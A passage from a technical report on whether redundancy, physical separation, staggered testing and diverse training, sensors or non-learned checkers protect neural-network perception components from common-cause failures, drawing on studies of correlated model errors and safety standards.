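The size of the problem depends on how θ varies for real trained components. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, came close to measuring this for image classifiers. They trained variants of one network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, changing one thing at a time, including the architecture, the training algorithm, the random starting point and the sample of training images. They compared which of 50,000 test images each variant got wrong. The overlap between two networks' errors was about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and none of the changes made much difference to it.

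The networks were right 69% of the time on average. At that accuracy, an agreement of 0.7 means that a second network repeats nearly 80% of the first one's errors. All thirteen networks in the comparison misclassified the same 14.3% of the images. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on fewer than one image in a million.

The pattern held for eleven models chosen to differ as much as possible in architecture, training objective and training data. On 46.0% of the images nearly all the models were right, and on 11.5% nearly all were wrong. When Meding and colleagues removed these very easy and very hard images, agreement between the models dropped, in many cases to nearly zero. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the removed images are the ones on which the models agreed, but Eckhardt and Lee's model also predicts it. Networks that make separate errors on images of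 medium difficulty look dependent when the very easy and very hard images are included.

A network that is wrong on three images in ten is far from accurate enough for a safety component, so it matters whether better models share fewer of their errors. Evidence from language models suggests that they share more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection, where random choice would produce 13%, and 60% of the time in the other. The agreement was higher between more accurate models. This measure is narrower than θ because it only covers cases where both models are wrong, but it matters for voting because a voter can detect a failure when the two channels give different wrong answers.

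Voting also stops helping once θ exceeds one half, because most channels are then wrong and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. All fifteen models failed on 1.6% of the questions, whereas fifteen independent models that were each right only half the time would all fail on about 0.003%.

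The overlap is stronger for some pairs than for others. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, made strongly correlated errors on small photographs. Their errors correlated only weakly with those of tree-based models and simpler classifiers. Littlewood and Miller's version of the formula, with its two difficulty functions, therefore seems to describe learned components better in general. However, the test used only 2,000 training images and 500 test images, and Li and colleagues did not try to make the models accurate, so some of the weak correlations may come from models that were poor at the task.

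### Latent faults and triggers in conventional systems

The objection at the start of this section is right that rooms and cabinets cannot change θ, but input-driven failure is not peculiar to machine learning. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007), a 2010 study led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the same mechanism in ordinary control electronics. Section 2.1 explains that a common-cause failure needs both a latent fault shared by several channels and a triggering condition that activates it in all of them at once. This applies to analog as well as digital systems, because a mistake in the requirements can put the same fault into either.

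The triggers fall into four groups. The first is human actions, such as a maintenance error or a command out of sequence. The second is external events, such as vibration, electrical surges or a failure that spreads from a neighbouring system. The third is temporal effects, such as a memory buffer that overflows after months of running. The fourth is the signal trajectory, the history of a channel's inputs and internal states. The NRC's study recommends separation, physical barriers and isolation against external events, and measures such as different input variables and different algorithms against a shared signal trajectory.

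Two identical software channels that read the same reactor instruments have the same weakness as two copies of a neural network. Both channels can mishandle the same input, even if they are in separate rooms.

Automotive engineers use almost the same scheme for perception systems. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the procedure in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles although nothing has broken. Developers search for functional insufficiencies and for the triggering conditions that expose them. A functional insufficiency takes the place of the latent fault, and the rest of the account stays the same:

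| Channels | Shared latent flaw | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Two valves | Seals of the same soft material | Sand in the pipe |
| Two software shutdown channels | Mishandling of one rare sequence of readings | That sequence occurs |
| Two pedestrian detectors | Few night scenes in the training data | A pedestrian in dark clothes at night |

Hardware reliability theory has a counterpart to the difficulty function. Littlewood describes a 1987 model by Hughes of a cooling system with two similar pumps. Some operating environments are more stressful than others, so the probability that a given type of pump fails varies between them. If the first pump fails to start, the environment is probably harsh, so the second pump is more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail is again the square of the average failure probability plus its variance, taken over environments instead of inputs. Littlewood's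 paper also gives a covariance form for pumps of different designs.

Shared stress and shared input differ in degree. Both are conditions that affect the two channels at once and vary in severity. Separation works for pumps because it can put them in different environments, and in the ideal case, where those environments are unrelated, the probability of a joint failure returns to p². But separating two computers does not give them different images. Looking for a shared flaw and a shared trigger still works for learned components, but awarding a point for a separate cabinet gives credit for removing a trigger that did not cause the joint failure.

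### What still sets learned components apart

A learned component that processes images has far more possible inputs than a conventional digital control system. Exhaustive testing is infeasible even for the conventional systems, according to the NRC's study, and Littlewood and colleagues call the set of possible demands on a reactor protection system extremely large. But those demands consist of temperatures, pressures and flow rates, which an engineer can divide into ranges and test on both sides of every limit. The number of possible one-megapixel colour images has more than seven million digits, and the images can't be arranged on a scale from "clearly a pedestrian" to "clearly not". Attackers create some of these images specifically to fool the detector.

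This affects how well anyone can estimate θ. For pumps, Littlewood expects data from many similar components in a small number of environments, which is enough to estimate how harsh each environment is. For software, he expects only two or three versions and a huge number of inputs, and commissioning dozens more versions just to learn which inputs are hard would be far too expensive. Training another network costs much less than hiring another team of programmers, and Meding and colleagues trained thirty networks for each of their three main datasets. A developer could estimate θ this way for any labelled image, but not for images that nobody has collected.

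Labels are needed because a learned component has no complete specification. Littlewood and colleagues point out that deciding whether a program has failed usually requires a specification that settles, for every demand, whether the output is acceptable. Shutdown software can come close to having one, for example "trip the reactor if the pressure in two of the four sensors exceeds this value". If both channels inherit a mistake from such a specification, a reviewer can in principle find it by reading the document. A pedestrian detector has only the instruction to find pedestrians and a large set of examples that people have labelled. Some of those labels will be wrong, which makes even the count of failures uncertain. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6% wrong labels for the ImageNet test images, although they found that these explain only a small part of the images that every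 network gets wrong.

A network's flaws are also present from the first day. The longer a valve goes without a proof test, the more likely it is to have seized, but a network with fixed weights does not get worse with age. Any image it would miss next year, it would also have missed on the day of installation, and the failure occurs only when such an image arrives. Conventional software does not wear out either. Littlewood adds that a pump may fail today in conditions in which it started yesterday, while a program that fails on an input will always fail on it.

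The two formulas give averages over all the versions that teams might have produced, so they are of limited use to an assessor judging a particular pair of detectors. Once A and B are trained and installed, each either misses a given image or does not, and their joint failure rate is the share of images in service that both miss. This rate can be much higher or lower than the average. In John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 separately written programs, for example, some sets of three voting programs were less reliable than some of the programs alone.

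An assessor therefore has to measure the overlap for each specific pair, which takes more test images when joint misses are rarer. A test on 100,000 representative images would contain about eight joint misses if the rate is 81 per million, and most likely none if the detectors are independent. For the pair with separate hard images, the assessor would need more than five million images to expect one joint miss. Successive video frames of the same pedestrian would not count as separate images, because a detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

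## Do physical separation and staggered testing protect learned components?

Physical separation limits how far a fire or a power cut can reach, and staggered testing limits how long a failed part can go unnoticed. Both address things that happen to equipment over time, and a computer that runs a neural network is equipment, so they keep some of their value when the redundant parts are pedestrian detectors instead of valves. How much they keep depends on where in the channel the failure starts.

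### The layers of a learned channel

A learned channel has four layers. At the bottom are the chip and its power supply. Above them is the runtime, meaning the operating system, drivers and libraries that execute the network. Then come the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and finally the input, such as a camera image. Suppose an engineer installs two copies of one network in separate racks, with separate power supplies, and feeds both from the same camera:

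| Layer | Failures that stay in one rack | Failures that reach both racks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and power | Overheating, power loss, a radiation strike | A design flaw in that model of chip |
| Runtime | A crash or a stalled process | A bug in a library that both racks use |
| Weights | A memory fault that flips a bit in one stored copy | A badly trained set of weights, loaded into both |
| Input | A damaged cable to one rack | Any image that the network gets wrong |

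Separation helps most at the chip layer. Power spikes, electrostatic discharge and radiation can make a processor return a wrong number without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, limits how often this may happen. Jha, Cui and colleagues, in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, give the limit for a self-driving car's main chip as fewer than 10 residual faults per billion hours at the strictest grade, ASIL D (Automotive Safety Integrity Level D).

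Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, reach that grade through duplication. According to *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms*, by Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, the manufacturer either runs the same work on two GPUs in lockstep and compares the results, or pairs the GPU with a different accelerator. The first option doubles the hardware cost and the second nearly doubles the design effort. Running the network twice on one GPU is cheaper, but the shared chip is then a common cause of failure. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* therefore makes the two runs differ, so that a single fault does not produce the same error in both.

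Ten faults per billion hours is one fault in about 11,400 years of continuous driving. If two identical detectors both missed the same pedestrian once every ten years, those misses would be over a thousand times as frequent as the chip faults that the standard allows. Duplicating the chip is still worthwhile, since a single chip may not meet the limit, but adding a third or fourth rack would not reduce the missed detections.

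At runtime, separation can protect the rest of the system from the learned components. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a computer on which a hypervisor (software that divides one machine into several) separates two domains. The learned components run in one domain on a general-purpose operating system. A safety monitor and a simpler controller run in the other, and the monitor switches to that controller if the system approaches an unsafe state. A crash in the first domain leaves the fallback intact. After a wrong answer, however, the fallback takes over only if the monitor detects the problem, which isolation can't guarantee.

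The right place for a redundant part therefore depends on the fault it should catch. *SafeDSE* (2026), a method for choosing redundancy patterns and assigning them to processors, has two patterns in which one part does the work and another checks it. They differ only in where the checker runs. Placing it on the same processor covers software faults, and placing it on another covers hardware faults. A question such as "are the channels on separate boards?" misses this distinction, because the answer earns the same points whichever fault the designer is worried about.

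### Two copies in lockstep

*Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* (Doran, Ielpo and colleagues, 2021) compares two designs for a redundant pair in factory equipment. The first uses two GPU boards, each with its own processor, memory and power supply, and a checker that compares their outputs. The second puts two copies of the network in isolated regions of a single field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with configurable circuits. The FPGA suits tight lockstep, in which the copies stay within a few clock cycles of each other. The GPU boards suit a looser arrangement in which each runs at its own pace and the checker waits for both results.

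The researchers timed an object-detection network, SSD MobileNet V2, on 500 images, running each image 100 times. Two GPU boards of the same model had different run-time distributions and different outliers, and the researchers could not explain why. On the FPGA they timed only one copy of the network, because the tight lockstep design was still under construction. They concluded that both forms of redundancy seemed feasible if the outliers could be explained, and saw an advantage in the FPGA because engineers already have an accepted procedure for isolating circuits on it.

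Doran and colleagues examined only whether the computation runs correctly, not whether the detections were right. Their design also shows why these two questions place conflicting demands on a system. The checker can only compare results from the same image, so the designers want both boards to receive the same image at the same moment. If the results match, the hardware is presumably healthy, but the results also match when both copies miss the same pedestrian.

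*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) notes that identical systems in different places are a sensible defence against fire, but that common-cause failures call for systems that differ. Its example is the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they shared a design. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to neural networks in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*. They see a conflict between functional safety standards and deep learning, whose behaviour depends on chance and on the training data, and propose redundant and diverse networks to reconcile the two. Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, where that work originated, have since tried more specific versions, with specialised networks and with altered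 inputs.

### Separate training data

The closest counterpart to a separate cabinet is a separate training set. If somebody mislabels a batch of images in one set, the network trained on the other set is unaffected. But two sets can have the same gap. If a collection has few night scenes, splitting it at random leaves few in each half, and two collections from different cities may both lack night scenes if nobody drove the camera cars after dark. Splitting a collection also gives each network less data to learn from, which may make it perform worse individually.

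Proposals for safety systems sometimes assume that training networks separately is enough to make them independent. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) presents an obstacle detector for freight trains with two channels that are meant to be statistically independent. The paper prefers that one channel use no AI, but accepts two differently trained networks as an alternative. *DRIVE Labs*, a post from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, describes three networks that find the drivable path in NVIDIA's driving software. It calls their outputs "largely independent" because the networks differ in training data and other respects.

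Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found an error correlation of about 0.60 between networks that differed in training data, architecture and random starting point. If two such networks are equally accurate, each fails on at least 60% of the inputs where the other fails. That is a beta factor of at least 60%, while Annex D allows at most 10%. Meding and colleagues likewise found that training networks on different samples of images made little difference to how much their errors overlapped. The University of York's guidance *Mitigating potential deviations* recommends considering diverse training sets, and adds that developers should not assume independence but should estimate correlation from experiments where they can.

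Training each network on the inputs that were difficult for the previous one works better than splitting the data at random. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues tested this on 12,630 photographs of German road signs in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*. They trained a first model on all the training images and a gate network to predict whether that model would be right. If the gate's confidence is too low, the image goes to a second model, trained on the images that the gate rejected. A third model handles what the second gate rejects, and a third gate can withhold the answer.

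| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 7,892 (62.5%) | 4,738 (37.5%) | 0 |
| First model and its gate | 6,658 (52.7%) | 700 (5.5%) | 5,272 (41.7%) |
| Three models and three gates | 8,094 (64.1%) | 1,003 (7.9%) | 3,533 (28.0%) |

Most of the drop in errors comes from the option to decline, since the first gate alone reduces wrong answers to 700. The later models answered 1,739 of the images that the first gate had rejected and got 1,436 of them right, whereas the first model would have got only 297 right. This is good evidence that specialised training can make different images hard for two models.

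This result is weaker evidence for a safety case, because a model that misreads more than a third of road signs leaves later models a lot of room for easy improvement. The models also work in sequence, so the 700 wrong answers that the first gate approved never reach another model. That gate is itself a learned component and has no redundancy.

### Different views and altered copies

Two channels can also receive different views of the same scene. Two cameras of the same kind at opposite ends of a windscreen have slightly different lines of sight, so one may capture a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from the other, but darkness affects both equally. Different kinds of sensor make the inputs differ more, and they belong under the question of different technology.

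Jha and colleagues separate computations in time rather than in space. In their system, DiverseAV, two copies of one driving program take turns processing the sensor frames. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, but their bits differ greatly. For example, if a grey pixel changes from brightness 95 to 96 in all three colours, 18 of its 24 bits change. A damaged arithmetic unit will therefore usually corrupt the two computations differently, so the copies send different commands to the brakes, throttle and steering.

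In a driving simulator with artificially induced GPU faults, DiverseAV caught 87% of the safety-critical errors, and 87% of its alarms were genuine. A detector that checked for sudden jumps in the output of a single copy caught 52%, and only 17% of its alarms were genuine. DiverseAV raised no alarms in fault-free runs. These are good results for a system that runs both copies on one chip, but Jha and colleagues exclude errors caused by unfamiliar input data. A hardware fault can affect brightness values of 95 and 96 very differently, but a neural network responds to them almost identically, so if one copy misses a pedestrian, the other usually will too.

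*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* makes the stronger claim that redundancy with altered inputs tolerates both hardware faults and inaccuracies of the model. The method runs a network two or three times on slightly different versions of an image, for example with a little random noise added, and checks whether the answers mean the same thing. The answers need not match bit for bit, because two runs can place a pedestrian at slightly different coordinates and both be correct. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain DIVRED* is a software tool that makes such alterations to images and video.

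For hardware faults, the reasoning is the same as for DiverseAV. For inaccuracies, the protection depends on how many of the network's errors remain after the alteration. If a detector misses a pedestrian by a narrow margin, a little noise could correct the error. But if the training data contained hardly any people in dark clothes at night, the detector will probably miss such a person with or without the noise. The beta factor of the pair is the share of errors that remain. For example, if a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and 70% of those misses remain with the noise, the pair misses 7 in 10,000 and β is 70%.

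A developer can measure the share of misses that altered inputs would catch by collecting images the detector gets wrong and running altered copies of them. The test takes little effort, and its result would be a far better basis for credit than the mere presence of an altered input. Larger alterations might catch more of the misses, but they also cause more disagreements over images the detector got right, and each disagreement may stop the machine unnecessarily.

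### Why staggered testing works for valves

Testing the two shut-off valves six months apart, instead of on the same day, halves the common-cause term because staff find a shared failure sooner. The 61508 Association generalises this to N channels. If τ is still the time between tests of the same channel, the common-cause part of the probability of failure on demand changes from

βλτ / 2

for simultaneous tests to

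βλτ / 2N

for evenly staggered ones. As with the pair of valves, anyone who finds a fault in one channel must then test all the others.

Staggering also reduces the chance that the valves fail separately, because they are never both at the end of their test interval. When one valve was tested t months ago, the other was tested t + τ/2 months ago. Averaging λt × λ(t + τ/2) over half an interval gives 5(λτ)²/24, where simultaneous tests give (λτ)²/3. The full formula for a staggered pair is then

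PFD ≈ 5[(1 − β)λτ]² / 24 + βλτ / 4

For the shut-off valves with a β of 10%, staggering the tests reduces the total from 10.1 to 5.2 failures per 10,000 demands. The limit for safety integrity level 3 is 10, so the pair meets this limit after a change to the maintenance calendar that costs almost nothing.

### A flaw that is there from the first day

Both formulas assume that the channels worked after the last test and that something has broken since. A trained flaw is present from the start and stays hidden until somebody finds it. The probability that both channels fail on a demand does not depend on τ, so shortening τ through maintenance scheduling does not reduce it.

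Repeating a test does not help either, because a network with fixed weights gives the same answers to the same images every time. Suppose a flaw affects one pedestrian image in 50,000 and the test set contains 10,000 labelled images. The chance that the set includes at least one image that reveals the flaw is 18%, and it stays at 18% however often staff repeat the test. With 10,000 new images each month, the chance grows:

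| Months of testing | Same images every month | New images every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 18% | 45% |
| 6 | 18% | 70% |
| 12 | 18% | 91% |

Repeating the test on standard images can reveal some faults. If a memory fault has altered the weights, or an update has changed how the software resizes camera images, the answers will probably change. Staggering the tests between channels shortens the time such faults go undetected, just as it does for valves. The test protects the lower layers of the channel, and a checklist could fairly give it the same credit as any other hardware test.

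The rule to check the other channel after one fails carries over to learned components better than the rest of staggered testing. If one detector misses a pedestrian, the second is more likely to miss that pedestrian than an average one. An engineer can run the image through the second detector within minutes, and through every other installation of either model, whereas a technician checking valves has to visit each one.

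### Staggered updates, silent running and fresh data

The closest counterparts of staggered testing are practices from software operations. The argument for using them with learned components relies on an analogy with valves and has no supporting field data.

Updating the two channels at different times protects against a bad update. If a retraining mistake makes the new model worse at spotting cyclists, the old model still runs in the other channel, and the two will disagree when the new one misses a cyclist. The delay between updates has to be long enough for such flaws to appear. For a flaw that affects one pedestrian in 50,000, the new model must encounter about 150,000 pedestrians to have a 95% chance of the flaw appearing at least once. A fleet of 500 cars that each pass 100 people a day would reach that number in three days, while a single detector at a crossing with 1,000 people a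 day would need five months. The delay is therefore better set by the number of people the system has encountered than by the calendar.

Staggered updates do not protect against flaws that the old and new models share, and models retrained on mostly the same data will share many. Staggering also keeps the old model, with its known mistakes, in service longer.

In silent running, which engineers often call shadow mode, the new model receives the live camera images and the system records its answers without acting on them. Engineers can then compare these answers with the old model's to find cases in which only one of the two is wrong. With the correlation of 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues found, the old model would repeat at least 60% of an equally accurate new model's misses, so at most 40% would show up as disagreements. People would have to label the images to find the rest. Silent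 running also cannot show what would happen if the new model were driving, because the old model's decisions determine which scenes come next.

Testing on fresh, labelled data is the only one of these practices that can find a flaw common to both models, provided the data contain the conditions that trigger it. A technician who finds a seized valve in a proof test can replace it with a sound one of the same type, but a developer who finds that a model misses a class of pedestrians has to retrain it, which may cause new mistakes elsewhere, or restrict where the system operates.

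One kind of failure in learned components, called drift, does arise over time. The weights stay the same but the world changes, for example when a new type of electric scooter appears on the streets or a camera lens gradually clouds over. Because the failure begins between two tests, the time it stays hidden matters again. If developers test both models on new data once a year, drift goes unnoticed for about six months on average. Testing every six months with half as much data reduces this to about three months, as long as the smaller batches are still large enough to reveal the drift. Staggering the tests of the two channels adds little. Staff stagger valve tests partly because a valve is out of service during its test, but developers can test a copy of each model while the originals keep working.

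Monitors can shorten the delay further by watching the inputs. *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (2024) proposes combining several kinds in one mechanism, including detectors for inputs unlike the training data, detectors for gradual shifts in the data and estimators of the network's certainty. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) adds a monitor that enforces explicit limits on the network's behaviour and moves the vehicle to a safe state when the network breaks them.

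Such monitors can catch drift and some unfamiliar scenes. They are much less likely to catch an ordinary-looking image that the network gets wrong, such as one resembling a group of mislabelled training images. A neural-network monitor trained on the same images as the detector may also accept inputs that the detector mishandles. An assessor should therefore measure how often the two fail on the same input before giving the monitor any credit as a separate safeguard.

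## Does using a different technology make neural networks diverse?

BETAPLUS gives its highest diversity scores to pairs such as a computer and a relay, which have few weaknesses in common.

An engineer could try to earn similar credit by running a pedestrian detector on a graphics processor and the same detector on an FPGA. This protects against a flaw in either type of chip, but both channels would still miss the same pedestrians. The technology of a learned channel includes its training and its sensor as well as its electronics, and a designer can change any of these. The following table lists the options from the smallest change to the largest:

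| What differs in the second channel | Shared cause it removes | What the channels still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Errors that depend on chance during training | Data, labels, architecture, input |
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one network design | Data, labels, input |
| Training objective | Some errors that both networks make on the training images | Gaps in the data, wrong labels, input |
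| Sensor | Conditions that defeat one type of sensor, such as darkness for a camera | The scene, and often the labels |
| No learning at all | Training data, labels and everything the network learned | The scene, often a sensor, the brakes |

### Can redundancy reduce the test data?

Gottschalk and colleagues tested most of these options to find out whether redundancy could reduce the number of images a developer needs to show that an automated car is safer than a human driver. From German traffic figures for 2019, they estimate that an average driver covers at least 250 million kilometres for each fatal accident they cause. Their most favourable assumptions are that the car should be ten times safer than a human, that perception may account for half the remaining risk, and that one labelled image per ten metres is enough. The developer then needs 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would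 cost about 1.16 trillion euros to label, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

Two independent networks would make the task much easier. If both must fail to cause an accident, each may fail with a probability equal to the square root of the system's limit, which takes far fewer images to demonstrate. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that 52 million images would be enough. If the networks' errors have a correlation ρ, however, and each network fails with a small probability p, then

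P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

This is the beta-factor model again, with ρ in place of β. A correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction in test images to a factor of about 100, which leaves 15 billion. The developer would also need to show that the correlation is low enough, and even if it were zero, this would take about as many images as testing the whole system directly.

### New random seeds and new architectures

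To measure the correlation, Gottschalk and colleagues recorded whether each of two networks was wrong on every test image. The correlation between the two records is 1 if the networks fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors are independent. The images were handwritten letters from EMNIST and small colour photographs in ten categories from CIFAR-10. The networks were simple, with two convolutional layers, or three where the architecture was meant to differ. The team repeated each comparison ten times.

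The table gives the average error rate of a single network and the correlation. The columns for both networks being wrong are calculated from these, assuming the two networks are equally accurate.

| What differs | Letters: one wrong | Letters: correlation | Letters: both wrong | Photos: one wrong | Photos: correlation | Photos: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random numbers in training | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 28% | 0.73 | 22% |
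| Architecture | 8.9% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 28% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Training data | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 34% | 0.66 | 26% |
| Data, architecture and type of random start | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 34% | 0.65 | 26% |

A new seed helps compared with an exact copy, which would repeat every error. On the letters, the second network repeated about 74% of the first one's errors, so both were wrong on 6.5% of images, instead of the 8.8% expected with an exact copy. Also changing the architecture made no difference. However, adding a third layer is a small change, and Gottschalk and colleagues didn't try networks of a completely different type.

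Separate training data lowered the correlation more than anything else, but it did not make the pair safer. The two networks were wrong together as often as before on the letters and more often on the photographs, because each network had become less accurate. It is unclear why they were less accurate, since Gottschalk and colleagues trained every network on half of the data to make the comparison fair. An assessor who gave credit for the lower correlation would be rewarding a change that did not reduce joint failures.

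The networks' errors were also most correlated when the networks were most certain. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the least uncertain group, the correlation between errors was 0.99 or higher for every combination of data and architecture. In the most uncertain group, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. Wrong labels may explain some of the confident errors, since two networks that read a mislabeled letter correctly would both be marked wrong. Still, a system that calls for help only when its networks are uncertain would miss most of these joint errors.

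Larger changes of architecture have not removed the overlap either. In another test, Li and colleagues used the same data to train two neural networks and a linear regression, a classical statistical method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs, to predict house prices. The errors of both networks correlated significantly with those of the linear regression. For language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses a regression to estimate the effect of a shared architecture separately from those of a shared developer and similar size. In one of its data sets, sharing an architecture raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by about 8 percentage points, a modest part of the overall agreement between models that are both wrong.

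Some designers nevertheless treat such changes as sufficient. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests building redundant AI modules from different architectures, data subsets or starting points, and says such ensembles combine models that make independent errors. The results above contradict this for starting points and data subsets. Models from different developers also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among three such models on forecasting questions, although *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found a weaker overlap, 0.38 to 0.65, on calculation problems.

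### Training networks to make different errors

A designer can also change the networks' training objective. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty to the usual objective. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer for a training image, training penalised the other for considering that answer likely. A weight set how much this penalty mattered relative to getting the answer right.

With a moderate weight, the correlation on the letters fell from 0.71 to about 0.5. The accuracy of the two networks' pooled predictions rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%, which removed roughly a seventh of the pair's errors. With a very high weight, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from over 91% to about 72%.

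Training five networks together had a similar result. With a weight of 10, at least one of the five was right on 97% of the letters, compared with 96% for five networks trained separately. At a weight of 100, this fell to 93%. One network stayed at 91% accuracy while the others dropped to 73%, 60%, 51% and 39%, so the networks differed mainly because four of them had become bad at the task. A version of the objective that penalised the correlation directly could make the correlation negative, but it improved the joint results less.

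The penalty also applies only to errors that the networks make during training. If the training set has no pedestrians in wheelchairs, the penalty cannot teach one network to recognise the wheelchair users whom the other misses. The networks' errors can therefore have a low correlation on test images from the same collection, while both networks still miss the same pedestrians on the street.

### Different sensors

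Using different algorithms cannot help if they all receive the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that voting AI agents built on different models still belong to one "epistemic fault domain", a group exposed to the same faulty evidence, if they all use the same corrupted database. The same applies to two different networks in a car that share a dazzled camera.

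To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional scans of handwritten digits, rotated them to five angles, flattened each into a picture, and trained one network on each angle. The average correlation between the five networks' errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for the five separately trained networks that all received the same letters. At least one network was right on 97% of the digits, while the individual networks were right on 70% to 82%.

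With those accuracies, five independent networks would all be wrong on about 0.1% of digits, but these were still all wrong on about 3%. For accurate networks, a correlation of 0.24 would mean a beta factor of about 24%, more than double the highest value in Annex D. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the correlations in their experiments would allow at most a tenfold reduction in test data. They also note that a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, differ more than two views of one scan. The test is therefore too harsh in that respect, but it is too gentle in another, because real sensors also have to cope with rain and darkness.

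Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied road scenes instead of single digits, using the driving simulator CARLA. Some of their systems combined different detection models, and others combined images from different cameras on the same vehicle. They compared all possible combinations of two and three versions, which shows how much overlap remains after each change.

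They count errors by object instead of by image. Suppose a scene contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The coverage, the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, is two thirds. The certainty, the share that both get right, is one third. No voting rule can do better than the coverage, because neither detector provides a correct answer for the dog. By these measures, the five networks with different views of the digits had a coverage of 97% and a certainty of 39%, so their performance in service would depend heavily on the voting rule.

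Nagao and Machida found that the overlap between pairs of versions was a useful guide for choosing a third. This would help a designer who is considering a second camera and a second model but can afford only one. The measure has a drawback for safety work because it gives a false detection the same weight as a missed person, so an assessor would want to count missed pedestrians separately. Darkness would still be a shared cause of failure for two cameras, and images from a simulator may not be difficult in the same ways as real ones.

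### A second channel that is not learned

The closest equivalent to pairing a computer with a relay is pairing a neural network with a channel that uses no machine learning. The second channel might use geometry or fixed rules that an engineer can inspect and verify. Usually it only checks the network's output and intervenes when something is wrong, an arrangement that safety engineers call a doer/checker pair.

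The catalogue in *SafeDSE* contains several such pairs alongside patterns with full replicas. In one pattern, two checkers examine the doer's output and check each other. In the 2-of-2 pattern, two complete channels run the same function and the system continues only while they agree. A third pattern has three versions and a voter. *SafeDSE* attaches placement rules to each pattern. For example, protection against random hardware faults requires the two 2-of-2 channels to run on processor cores with separate power and clock, and protection against systematic faults requires two different types of core.

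In these rules, "diverse" means only that the core types differ. SafeDSE excludes application design faults that recur in every implementation and common causes that affect more than one of the separate power and clock regions. These exclusions are reasonable for its purpose of assigning functions such as speech processing to processors. Its generated safety arguments leave the engineer to prove claims about common causes and about whether a checker detects errors. But for a learned component, the excluded faults matter most, and two copies of one pedestrian detector on different types of core could satisfy every placement rule for the 2-of-2 pattern.

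A doer/checker pair suits learned components better, if the checker does not use the same network. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for cars. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a learned system drives and a safety layer watches for obstacles that the learned system has missed. The safety layer uses a conventional algorithm to group LiDAR points into objects, and detects that something is there without trying to recognise what it is.

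The algorithm's advantage is that engineers can work out when it must succeed. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. An obstacle half a metre high is then certain to be detected within 30 metres. If the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in that distance from about 58 km/h. For an obstacle only 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed distance is 10 metres and the safe speed falls to about 30 km/h. These values are invented, but they show how the formula turns a limit of the detector into a speed limit for the car. A pedestrian detector based on a neural network has no comparable formula.

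### Letting the checker use the learned system's output

Perception Simplex is safe but often brakes unnecessarily, because it does not know which lane an obstacle is in. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. An obstacle in the car's own lane still triggers the brakes, one in the next lane only makes the car release the throttle, and the system ignores anything further away.

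The tests in the CARLA simulator created faults by replaying the driving commands from an empty road in a scene with a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone hit it in all ten runs, while both Simplex versions stopped every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, none of the systems hit it, but Perception Simplex completed the route in one of ten runs and the new Simplex version in seven.

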